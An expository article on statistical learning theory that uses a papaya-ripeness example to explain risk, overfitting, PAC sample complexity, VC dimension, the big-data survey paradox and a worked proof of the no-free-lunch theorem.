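# Sample complexity, the no-free-lunch theorem and the margin of a data set: when more data does not mean better learning

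## What it means to learn from examples

Statistical learning theory is a branch of mathematics and computer science that studies when a program can learn a reliable general rule from a limited number of examples. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, trace it to Russia in the 1960s and its wide popularity to the 1990s, when the support vector machine, a method for sorting objects into classes, became a standard tool. A central quantity in the theory is sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. The no-free-lunch theorem, a central negative result, shows that no single number of examples is enough for every task. Any guarantee that a given number is enough therefore depends on an assumption about the task. One such assumption concerns the margin of the data set, which is the distance from the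 best separating plane to the nearest point.

All of this uses the same set-up, which a fruit stall is enough to explain.

### The task, the sample and the risk

A newcomer to an island wants to judge whether a papaya is ripe before buying it. The example is adapted from *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), which asks whether the fruit is tasty. The newcomer measures the papaya's colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and its softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Each papaya is then a point x in a square, with a label y that is 1 if the papaya is ripe and 0 if it is not. A classifier h assigns a label to every point of the square, so choosing a classifier means choosing which region counts as ripe.

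The task is a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y). It determines how often papayas of each colour and softness occur, and how likely a papaya with those measurements is to be ripe. The training set S consists of n papayas that the shopper has drawn from D, measured and cut open. A learner is any rule that takes S and returns a classifier.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list what this set-up assumes about D. D can be any distribution, and the shopper does not know it, but it must stay the same over time, and the n examples must be independent draws from it. Plenty of real data break the last condition. In drug discovery, their example, testing a chemical compound is expensive, so chemists test a few that they have picked by hand, and those few do not represent the rest. A shopper who buys only from the one seller who sorts his fruit has the same problem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn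 (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call this condition a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, a philosopher's phrase for the belief that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

The measurements do not always determine the label. Two papayas can have the same colour and softness but different ripeness labels, either because someone recorded a label wrongly or because ripeness also depends on something that was not measured.

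The risk of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh papaya from the task:

L(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody can compute this number without knowing D. The shopper can compute the training error L_S(h), the fraction of the n training papayas that h mislabels. If the shopper chose the classifier before seeing these papayas, the training error is a good estimate of the true risk. For a classifier with a true risk of 0.2, the training error typically falls within about 0.04 of that on 100 papayas, and within about 0.004 on 10,000. But a learner picks a classifier that did well on those same papayas, so the training error is no longer a fair test.

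### A learner that memorises

The extreme case is a learner that stores every papaya in S. Its classifier repeats the stored label for any papaya whose measurements exactly match a stored one, and answers "not ripe" for all others. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example, the papayas are spread evenly over a square of area 2, and the ripe ones are exactly those inside a smaller square of area 1. The training error is 0. But a fresh papaya will practically never match a stored one exactly, so the classifier calls practically all fresh papayas unripe and is wrong half the time, whether S holds ten papayas or ten million. Tossing a coin for the unseen fruit would also give a risk of one half.

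This is overfitting, where a learner fits the training set well but the fit does not carry over to the task. An overfitted learner can do worse than a coin toss. *Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides by He (2021), gives an example in which every label in the task is 1. The learner memorises three points and answers 0 elsewhere, so its training error is 0 and its risk is 1.

Searching for the best-fitting polynomial boundary, with no limit on its degree, may produce the memoriser, even though that rule looks contrived. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book shows why. The negative of the product of the squared distances from x to each ripe papaya in the sample is a polynomial that equals zero at those papayas and is negative everywhere else. The rule "ripe when the polynomial is at least zero" is therefore the memoriser.

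Milder versions occur in ordinary curve fitting. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, fits polynomials of rising degree to a few noisy points scattered around a cubic curve. Here the labels are numbers, and the error is the average squared difference between the predictions and the labels. A straight line has an error of 1.71 on the training points and 1.22 on fresh test points. At degree 3 the training error falls to 0.23 and the test error to 0.34. At degree 9 the training error is 0.07, but the test error rises to 3.08. At degree 14 the training error is 0.00 and the test error is 778,473.

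### Hypothesis classes and inductive bias

The standard remedy is to limit the choice of classifiers before looking at the data. A hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers the learner chooses from, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses one with the lowest training error in H. For papayas, H could be the set of all upright rectangles in the square, each of which classifies a papaya as ripe if its colour lies between two limits and its softness between two others. If some rectangle gets all the training papayas right, one way to carry out ERM is to draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the ripe ones. If the true region of ripe papayas is also a rectangle, the drawn rectangle lies inside it, and the classifier errs only on papayas in the strip between the two borders. This strip narrows as the training set gains ripe papayas near the true border. The memoriser never improves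 in this way, because it gives no useful prediction for papayas it has not seen.

The shopper chooses rectangles because she knows other fruit and expects a papaya to be ripe in some middle range of colour and softness. That expectation is an inductive bias, which is anything beyond the data that makes a learner prefer some predictions on unseen inputs to others. The data cannot supply this bias, because any set of papayas already cut open is compatible with every possible labelling of the papayas still on the stall. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) starts from the same point, that deductive logic forces no relationship between seen and unseen data.

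A hypothesis class is a hard bias, since it excludes everything outside it. A learner can also keep a very large class and prefer some members to others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with high-degree polynomials and a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. When the data lie on a straight line, the learner returns that line because it has the smallest penalty of all the curves that fit the data perfectly. On three test problems and over a range of sample sizes, Wilson's penalised polynomial of degree 15 did as well as or better than unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15.

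Large neural networks often reach zero training error and still predict well on fresh data, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. So the memoriser fails because of what it predicts between the examples, not because it fits them perfectly.

Researchers dispute whether a preference for simple classifiers explains the success of such networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this explanation leaves a gap. Classical theory proves that a small enough class keeps training error close to risk, but they find no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single classifier. Wilson points to a bound that seems to fill the gap. It gives every classifier a weight before the data arrive, and it limits the risk to the training error plus a term that grows as the weight of the chosen classifier shrinks. But the bound holds for any weights, so it doesn't determine which to pick.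 It is useful only if a classifier with a large weight also fits the data, and that depends on the task. The learner therefore still needs a prior belief like the shopper's belief about fruit, but uses it to choose the weights instead of the class.

### Where the error comes from

Even a shopper who knew D perfectly would make mistakes. The best possible rule is to call a papaya ripe when papayas with its measurements are ripe at least half the time. If 60% of the papayas with a certain colour and softness are ripe, this rule is wrong about the other 40%. The risk of this rule is the Bayes error, written L* here, and no predictor has a lower risk.

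Let h_H be the best classifier in the class H and ĥ the one that the learner actually returned. The risk of ĥ then splits into three parts:

L(ĥ) = L* + [L(h_H) − L*] + [L(ĥ) − L(h_H)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the choice to H. The second is the estimation error, which comes from seeing a sample instead of the whole task. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include L* in the approximation error, so their figures for it are higher. The number of examples n affects only the estimation error, because the other two parts depend on the task and the class.

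We usually cannot measure these parts because D is unknown. Rosenberg (2018), in *Excess Risk Decomposition*, avoids this problem by inventing a task in which D is known. His points are blue or orange, but we can treat them as ripe or unripe papayas. The papayas are spread evenly over the square, and each is ripe with probability 0.9 if its colour value exceeds its softness value, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The Bayes error is therefore 0.1. The classifiers are decision trees, which classify a papaya using a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one measurement, such as "is the colour above 0.5?". The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions it uses for any one papaya.

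A tree of depth 1 can only cut the square in two. The best such cut disagrees with the diagonal on a quarter of the square, where the tree is wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%. Its risk is therefore 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, and more data doesn't lower it. Deeper trees approximate the diagonal with a finer staircase, and Rosenberg trained several of them on samples of different sizes.

| Tree depth | Examples n | Best risk in the class | Risk of the trained tree | Difference |
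| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.150 | 0.176 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 0.102 | 0.146 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.019 |

(Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.) With 1,024 examples, depth 4 beats depth 8, even though a learner allowed to go to depth 8 can also choose any depth-4 tree. The best tree in the larger class is better but harder to find. With eight times the data, the order reverses. The depth-8 tree reaches 0.121, slightly below 0.125, the best a depth-4 tree could do even with infinite data. Rosenberg therefore advises practitioners to use a bigger class as more data come in.

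The difference column includes both estimation error and what Rosenberg calls optimisation error. Finding the tree with the lowest training error is hard, so practical methods look for a good tree instead, and the optimisation error is whatever error this adds.

The table does not imply that estimation error always goes to zero. Polynomial boundaries of unlimited degree can fit the ripe region of the memoriser's task as closely as one likes, so the approximation error of that class is essentially zero. But ERM over the class may still return the memoriser, with an estimation error of about one half at every n.

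A less artificial case is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a fresh papaya the label of the most similar one in the sample. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf apply it to a task where every input has label 1 with probability 0.9, so the Bayes error is 0.1. The rule errs when exactly one of the fresh example and its neighbour has the rare label, so its error is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, however large the sample. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls this intermediate kind of overfitting *tempered*, meaning that the predictor is roughly right everywhere but fitting the sample perfectly still noticeably increases its error.

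Charles Stone proved in 1977 that if a rule takes a majority vote among the k nearest neighbours, and k grows with the number of examples n but more slowly than n, then its risk converges to the Bayes error for every distribution. The theorem concerns the limit, so it does not give the number of papayas needed to bring the risk within 0.05 of the Bayes error.

### Realizable and agnostic learning

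Any guarantee based on a finite sample has to allow for bad luck. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine an island where 70% of the papayas are good and a shopper who happens to taste only bad ones. With five papayas, this has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. ERM may then return a rule that labels every papaya bad, which has a risk of 0.7. A guarantee therefore allows a failure probability δ for misleading samples and an error ε for the details that even a representative sample misses.

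The baseline for the error ε depends on what we assume about the class H. In the realizable case, some classifier in H has zero risk. For example, a rectangle might separate ripe from unripe papayas without exception, though this is unlikely with real fruit. When the assumption holds, the Bayes error and the approximation error are both zero, so all the remaining risk is estimation error. A guarantee can then bound the risk itself, which is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

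The agnostic case drops the assumption and compares the learner with the best classifier in H. The guarantee becomes

L(ĥ) ≤ L(h_H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This guarantee still applies when labels are noisy or the class is poorly chosen, but it is weaker. A learner restricted to Rosenberg's depth-1 trees could meet it with ε = 0.05 and still mislabel 35% of the papayas. The guarantee limits only the estimation error. Whether the class is any good depends on what the shopper knew about fruit beforehand.

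## Sample complexity: how many examples a learner needs

A learner can guarantee error at most ε, with failure probability at most δ, only if it has been trained on enough examples. The usual framework for working out how many is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Probably" refers to δ, and "approximately correct" to ε.

### One number for every task

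Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a hypothesis class H PAC learnable if there exist a learner and a function n(ε, δ) with the following property. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and for every task in which some classifier in H has zero risk, n(ε, δ) examples are enough for the learner to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier with risk at most ε. The sample complexity of H is the smallest such number. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) takes the minimum over all learners, so the sample complexity depends on the class and not on any one learner. The agnostic version covers every task and requires only that the risk be at most ε above that of the best classifier in H.

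This definition fixes the learner and the number of examples, n, before the task. The shopper must choose n knowing only H, ε and δ, and the same n must be enough on every island.

A guarantee is much weaker if the sample size it requires can depend on the task. Suppose that papayas ripen in bands, so that fruit with a softness between 0 and 0.1 is ripe, fruit between 0.1 and 0.2 is not, and so on. With ten bands, the nearest-neighbour rule does well after a few hundred papayas. If the same range is split into a thousand bands, a few hundred papayas leave most bands unseen, and the rule does little better than a coin toss. Some sample size is enough for any given number of bands, but the size needed grows without limit as bands are added. Stone's theorem on nearest neighbours gives this weaker kind of guarantee.

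Some writers also speak of the sample complexity of a single task. This only makes sense for a fixed learner. Otherwise the answer is zero, because a learner that ignores the data and always returns the right classifier for that task needs no examples. Practitioners usually want the single-task number, but it depends on the unknown distribution D. The worst-case number doesn't depend on D, but it has to cover tasks that the practitioner will never meet.

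A middle course is to fix how often each input occurs and let only the labels vary. If papayas come in ten grades of softness, the banded rules amount to at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different classifiers, and the bound for finite classes gives one sample size that is enough for all of them.

### Counting a finite class

Suppose H contains finitely many classifiers and one of them has zero risk. ERM then returns a classifier with no training errors, and fails only if that classifier's risk is above ε.

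A bad classifier labels a random papaya correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore labels all n training papayas correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad classifiers, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So

P[some bad classifier fits all n examples] ≤ |H| e^(−εn).

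The right-hand side is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

For a million classifiers and ε = δ = 0.01, this gives ln(10⁸)/0.01, or 1,843 examples. The proof requires the examples to be independent but uses nothing else about D, so the same 1,843 papayas are enough on any island where one of the million classifiers is perfect. For the 1,024 classifiers on the ten grades of softness, 1,154 examples are enough.

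The number of examples needed depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Going from a million classifiers to a trillion raises the number from 1,843 to 3,224. With a million classifiers, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises it from 1,843 to 2,764. Improving accuracy has a larger effect, since reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the number by ten.

Even a finite class can be too large for the bound to be practical. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of all predictors that a C++ program of at most 10⁹ bits can compute. The natural logarithm of the size of this class is about 693 million, so at ε = 0.01 the bound is about 69 billion examples.

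### Why an imperfect class costs more

In the agnostic case a single mistake no longer rules a classifier out, because even the best classifier in H makes some. The learner has to compare error rates instead. For a classifier chosen before the data arrive, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that its training error differs from its risk by more than t:

P[|L_S(h) − L(h)| > t] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

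Suppose that the training error of every classifier in H is within ε/2 of its risk. Then the risk of the classifier that ERM returns is at most its training error plus ε/2. Its training error is no higher than that of the best classifier in H, which is at most that classifier's risk plus ε/2. The total loss against the best classifier is therefore at most ε. Putting t = ε/2 into Hoeffding's inequality and applying the union bound gives

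n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

With a million classifiers and ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to 382,277 examples, about 207 times as many as in the realizable case.

The agnostic case needs more examples than the realizable case almost entirely because the number required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the realizable case, a classifier with risk ε makes a mistake about once in every 1/ε papayas, and one mistake is enough to rule it out. In the agnostic case, the learner may have to distinguish a classifier with a risk of 0.20 from one with a risk of 0.21. The typical gap between training error and risk shrinks like 1/√n, so getting it below ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². Halving ε therefore doubles the sample in the realizable case and quadruples it in the agnostic case.

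Cases in between need an intermediate number of examples. On n examples, the training error of a classifier with risk r typically differs from r by √(r(1 − r)/n), which is small when r is small. With 10,000 papayas, the difference is 0.004 for a risk of 0.2 but only 0.001 for a risk of 0.01. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) describes a learner whose guarantee matches the known lower bounds up to constants. The guarantee has the realizable rate when the best classifier in the class has zero risk, the usual agnostic rate when that risk is well above zero, and intermediate rates in between.

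The 1/ε² rate can come from a class that lacks the correct rule, as well as from noisy labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the input fully determines the label, but by a rule that need not be in H. The number of examples needed then depends on the diameter of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its classifiers disagree. Ben-David and Ruth Urner had shown in 2014 that a class with infinite diameter needs on the order of 1/ε² examples even though the labels contain no noise. The class of rectangles has infinite diameter, because two rectangles can disagree on infinitely many points. So if colour and softness determine ripeness exactly but the ripe region is an oval, a shopper trying to do nearly as well as the best rectangle still faces the 1/ε² rate.

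When the diameter K is finite, memorising helps, because a learner that has seen an input knows its label and is uncertain only about inputs it has not seen. Ben-David and colleagues combine ERM with memorisation to get a learner that needs on the order of K^(1/3)/ε examples, for fixed δ and class complexity and ignoring logarithmic factors. They also construct classes for which no learner can do substantially better.

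### An infinite class that is learnable

The union bound gives no useful guarantee when |H| is infinite, but some infinite classes are easy to learn. The standard example is the class of thresholds. Suppose that a papaya is ripe exactly when its softness is at least some number a*, which the shopper does not know. Any real number could be the threshold, so the class is infinite. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no single value of softness has positive probability.

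We can mark off two strips of softness values, one just below the true threshold a* and one just above it, so that a random papaya falls in each strip with probability ε. The learner places its threshold between the softest unripe papaya in the sample and the firmest ripe one. If the sample includes a papaya from each strip, the learner's threshold falls inside one of the strips. The learner then mislabels only papayas between its threshold and a*, which have a total probability of at most ε.

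So the learner can fail only if the sample misses one of the strips. All n papayas miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn), and they miss at least one of the two with probability at most 2e^(−εn). This is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / ε.

If one side of a* has probability less than ε, the learner's error on that side cannot exceed ε, and the argument still works. For ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is 530 papayas.

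The same idea works for a learner that picks the smallest rectangle around the ripe papayas in the sample. Its errors all lie in the gap between that rectangle and the true one. In an exercise, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David place a strip of probability ε/4 along the inside of each side of the true rectangle. If the sample has a papaya in every strip, the gap has a probability of at most ε. The sample misses some strip with probability at most 4e^(−εn/4), so n ≥ 4 ln(4/δ)/ε is enough, or 2,397 papayas when ε and δ are both 0.01.

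A cruder method uses the fact that a computer stores each of a rectangle's four limits in 64 bits, so there are at most 2²⁵⁶ rectangles. The finite-class bound then gives 18,205 papayas, nearly eight times as many, and this number would change if the computer stored the limits differently. The strip argument gives a better bound because it uses the geometry of rectangles, whereas the union bound counts nearly identical rectangles as separate chances of being misled.

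### Shattering and the VC dimension

Sample complexity therefore depends on how many ways a class can label a set of points, not on how many classifiers it contains. A class shatters a set of points if, for every assignment of the labels 0 and 1 to them, some classifier in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension V of a class, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. If it shatters sets of every size, V is infinite.

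Thresholds on a line, with "ripe" to the right, can label any single point either way. But they cannot label the left of two points ripe and the right one unripe, so their VC dimension V is 1.

If points on a line are labeled "ripe" inside an interval and "unripe" outside it, different intervals can label two points in all four possible ways. No interval can make the outer two of three points ripe and the middle one unripe, so the VC dimension V is 2.

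For rectangles, V = 4. If four points lie at the tips of a diamond, a rectangle can enclose any selection of them and leave out the others. With any five points, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest also contains the remaining point, because its coordinates lie between theirs. No rectangle can therefore label that point unripe and the rest ripe.

The banded rules shatter any finite set of distinct softness values, since narrow enough bands can label each value independently, so their V is infinite.

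In these examples V equals the number of limits that define a rule, but this is not true in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a class of rules on the line that has one parameter, the frequency of a sine wave, and an infinite VC dimension, because a high enough frequency can fit any labelling of suitably chosen points. The VC dimension of a finite class H is at most log₂|H| and may be far smaller. For example, thresholds on a scale of a million grades form a class of about a million classifiers, but the class has V = 1.

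A shattered set is an obstacle to learning. Suppose H shatters a set of 2n points and a task puts all its probability on that set. A sample of n examples covers at most half of the points, and H contains a classifier for every labelling of the rest, whatever labels the sample has. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for any learner there is then a task where some classifier in H is perfect but the learner's risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A class with an infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so it isn't PAC learnable. An extreme case is the class of all functions on an infinite set of inputs.

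A finite VC dimension is also sufficient for learning. By a result usually called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension V can label n points in at most as many ways as there are to choose V or fewer of them. For a fixed V, this bound grows like a power of n. For rectangles and 100 papayas it is about 4.1 million, however many rectangles there are, compared with about 10³⁰ possible labellings. The proof of sufficiency first replaces the unknown risk with the error on a second sample, and then applies a union bound over labellings instead of classifiers.

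| Rules for ripeness | VC dimension | Examples that are enough in the realizable case, ε = δ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds on softness | 1 | 530 |
| Intervals of softness | 2 | 1,060 |
| Any million rules | at most 19 | 1,843 |
| Rectangles of colour and softness | 4 | 2,397 |
| Banded rules, any number of bands | infinite | no number |

The figure for intervals comes from the strip argument with two strips of probability ε/2. The third column does not rise strictly with V because its entries come from different proofs, each of which gives a number of examples that is enough, not the smallest possible number.

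### The fundamental theorem and its rates

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning combines these results. For classification with two labels, the following statements are equivalent: H has a finite VC dimension, H is PAC learnable, H is agnostically PAC learnable, and any ERM rule learns it in either setting. In its quantitative form, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state it, the agnostic sample complexity is

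(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

up to constant factors. The realizable sample complexity lies, again up to constants, between

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε and (V ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it shows how the number of examples scales but not its exact value. Hanneke quotes explicit lower bounds. When ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100, every learner needs at least (V − 1)/(32ε) examples and at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ). For the papaya rectangles at ε = δ = 0.01, these bounds are 10 and 456, so the true sample complexity lies between 456 and 2,397.

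The factor ln(1/ε) in the realizable upper bound is 4.6 at ε = 0.01 and 6.9 at ε = 0.001, which hardly matters to a practitioner, but theorists spent decades on whether it was necessary. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) reviews the answer, which depends on what the learner may return. A proper learner must return a member of H, and for some classes every proper learner needs the extra factor. An improper learner may return any classifier and can avoid it.

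Hanneke's learner is improper. It trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data, each fitting its own part perfectly, and takes a majority vote. If one classifier h errs on a large region, other parts of the data contain examples from that region. A classifier g that fits those examples errs on only a small share of the region, so h and g seldom make the same mistake. The majority vote is wrong only where at least half of the classifiers are wrong. By arranging the overlaps recursively, Hanneke proved that a constant times (V + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, which settles the sample complexity of the realizable case.

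The construction is slow because it needs a great many subsamples. Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging, a much older method, needs as few examples up to a constant factor, and that a logarithmic number of subsamples is enough. Leo Breiman proposed bagging in 1996. It draws random subsamples of the training set, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote.

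Plain ERM already achieves the optimal rate in the general agnostic case, a result that Zou (2026) credits to Michel Talagrand in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*. Voting can remove a logarithmic factor from the sample complexity when the class contains a perfect classifier, but it cannot reduce 1/ε² to 1/ε when the best classifier in the class has a substantial risk.

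### What the number takes for granted

Whether 2,000 papayas are enough to learn to predict ripeness depends on what the learner assumes about the task. By the bounds above, they are enough if ripeness depends on a threshold. For rectangles, they are fewer than the bound requires for a guarantee, though they may still be enough. For a million rules, none of them perfect, they are far too few for a guarantee at ε = 0.01.

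The shopper also has to choose the class before looking at the papayas. If she looks first and then picks the best-fitting of a hundred classes, the union bound has to cover all hundred. Counting only the chosen class understates the number of ways the sample could have misled her.

Sample complexity can also greatly overestimate how many examples a particular task needs, because it covers the worst task in the class. A linear classifier on p features has a VC dimension of p + 1. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.01, Hanneke's lower limit means that no learner can guarantee success on every linearly separable task with fewer than 31,250 examples. Particular tasks may need far fewer, and bounds that use the margin instead of the VC dimension are one way to exploit this.

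A sample of the required size does not make up for a poor hypothesis class, because the agnostic guarantee is only relative to the best classifier in that class.

### When the examples are not random draws

Each of the proofs treats the n examples as independent draws from D. If the examples come from somewhere else, they are less informative than n such draws. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calculated how much less for the simplest kind of learning, estimating an average.

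Take a population of N people, of whom a share f answer a survey. Let G be 1 for a person who supports a certain candidate and 0 for anyone else, and let R be 1 for a person who answers and 0 for one who does not. The average of G among those who answer is the average of R × G over the whole population, divided by f. If one subtracts the population average of G, what remains is the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation ρ times two standard deviations, which here are √(f(1 − f)) for R and σ for G. Hence

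error of the survey average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

This algebraic identity assumes that people's answers are true, but nothing about how they came to answer. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and its typical size is about 1/√N.

A simple random sample of m people has a mean squared error of about σ²/m. Equating this with the square of the survey's error gives the effective sample size,

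m = f / ((1 − f) ρ²).

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, with about 231.6 million eligible voters. Suppose that 1% of them, about 2.3 million people, answer polls, and that ρ is 0.005 in size. Then m = (0.01/0.99)/0.000025, or 404. In an evenly divided electorate, a correlation of this size means that about 0.95% of one candidate's supporters answer, against 1.05% of the other's, so the first candidate gets 47.5% in the poll instead of 50%. A pollster who treats the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 points, when the actual error is 2.5 points.

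More answers of the same kind help very little. If 2% of voters answer and ρ stays the same, the effective sample size rises to 816, so another 2.3 million answers add about as much information as 412 randomly chosen people. Meng summarizes the effect as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves," because the reported margin of error shrinks anyway.

The value 0.005 is based on real data. Meng compared the raw answers to a large election study with the actual result and found a ρ of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. This comparison was possible only after the election because everyone in the sample has R = 1, so the sample alone gives no direct information about ρ.

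The identity applies to classifiers too. Fix a classifier h and let G be 1 for each papaya on the island that h mislabels and 0 otherwise. The population average of G is the risk of h, and the sample average is its training error. If a seller's sorting creates a correlation of 0.005 between a papaya reaching the stall and h mislabeling it, then the training error on 1% of the island's papayas estimates the risk about as accurately as the error on 404 random ones would. Applying Hoeffding's inequality with n in the millions would give a bound that is much too tight.

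COVID-19 vaccination provided an unusually clear test because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose. A survey run by the Delphi group with Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 in each wave, and a panel run by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000.

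| Survey | Responses per wave | Error in May 2021, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 | 4.2 |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Delphi–Facebook put the share of people vaccinated at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). Bradley and colleagues found that Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10. A random sample of nine people would typically miss a true share of 53% by about 17 points, which is also the gap between Delphi–Facebook's figure and the CDC's. The CDC's count had errors too, but even if it was off by 5%, Delphi–Facebook's estimate was still between 14 and 20 points too high.

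A similar comparison in India had the same result. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared an online survey with a median of 25,000 respondents a week to a designed survey with 2,700. The median effective sample size was 2 for the online survey and 9 for the designed one. In the published version, their average errors were 37 and 14 points, even after the answers to both were weighted to resemble the population.

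Meng hoped that ρ, once known from one election, could help correct the next. German vaccination surveys suggest this is risky. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 of them and found that 29 differed significantly from the official rate, with a median error of 9.8 points. Of the eight surveys that started by June 2021, seven underestimated the rate. Yet 24 of the 29 significant errors were overestimates, so the bias had changed direction within months, and a correction fitted to the early surveys would have made the later ones less accurate.

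*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Delphi–Facebook side, objects that the data defect correlation doesn't help researchers judge a large survey for their own purpose, and calls for better tools to measure sampling bias and measurement error. Meng makes the related point that a data set can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. A seller who stocks only soft papayas will mislead a shopper who wants to know what share of the island's fruit is ripe. But if ripeness depends on colour alone, and he stocks every colour, she can still learn from his stall which colour indicates ripeness.

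## The no-free-lunch theorem: why no fixed amount of data suffices for every task

Every sample size in the previous section was for a hypothesis class that the shopper had chosen beforehand. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that if she knows nothing about fruit and assumes nothing, no fixed number of papayas is enough for every task. For every learner and every sample size, there is a task on which that learner does badly but another learner would do well.

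### The theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state it as follows. Let X be the set of possible inputs, let A be any learner for tasks with two labels, and let n be any number smaller than half the number of inputs in X. Then there is a task D with two properties:

1. Some classifier f has a risk of zero on D.
2. With probability at least 1/7 over the draw of n training examples, the classifier that A returns has a risk of at least 1/8.

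Because of the first property, other learners can do well on this task. By the bound for finite classes, ERM over any class of a million classifiers that includes f needs only 148 examples to bring the risk down to 1/8 with probability 99%. A does badly only because it does not favour f or any classifier close to it.

### The proof

Suppose, for example, that the shopper records only whether a papaya is yellow and whether it is soft. There are four kinds of papaya, and 2⁴ = 16 ways of deciding which kinds are ripe. She cuts open two papayas of different kinds, which leaves four possible labellings of the two kinds she has not seen. Whatever she predicts for those two kinds, both predictions are right under one labelling, one is wrong under two labellings, and both are wrong under the last. Averaged over the four labellings, she is wrong about one of the four kinds, so if all kinds are equally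 common her average risk is 1/4.

The general proof replaces the four kinds with 2n inputs.

1. Choose 2n inputs from X, and let each of them have probability 1/(2n).
2. There are 2^(2n) ways to label these inputs. Each labelling f defines a task in which the label of x is always f(x), so f has zero risk on its own task.
3. Fix the sequence of n inputs that the learner sees. The labelling has no influence on which inputs turn up, so it is enough to show, for each sequence, that the learner's risk averaged over all labellings is at least 1/4.
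4. At least n of the 2n inputs are missing from the sequence. Take one of them, v, and sort the labellings into pairs that agree on every input except v. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training set, so the learner returns the same classifier for both. Its prediction for v is right under one of them and wrong under the other. Averaged over all labellings, the learner's error at v is therefore exactly 1/2.
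5. The unseen inputs together have a probability of at least 1/2, and the average error on each is 1/2, so the average risk is at least 1/4.
6. The worst labelling is at least as bad as the average one. For some f, then, the learner's expected risk is at least 1/4.

The last step turns an expected risk of 1/4 into the probability in the theorem. Let q be the probability that the risk is at least 1/8. Since the risk is never more than 1, its expected value is at most q + (1 − q)/8. This can reach 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7.

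Sutherland (2023), in *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch*, shortens the middle steps of the proof by drawing the labelling at random. Every label is then a fair coin toss, and the labels in the training set give no information about the others. The proof's only assumption about the learner is that its classifier depends solely on the training set, so it covers nearest-neighbour rules and neural networks alike. A related theorem by David Wolpert averages over all possible tasks instead of picking the worst one.

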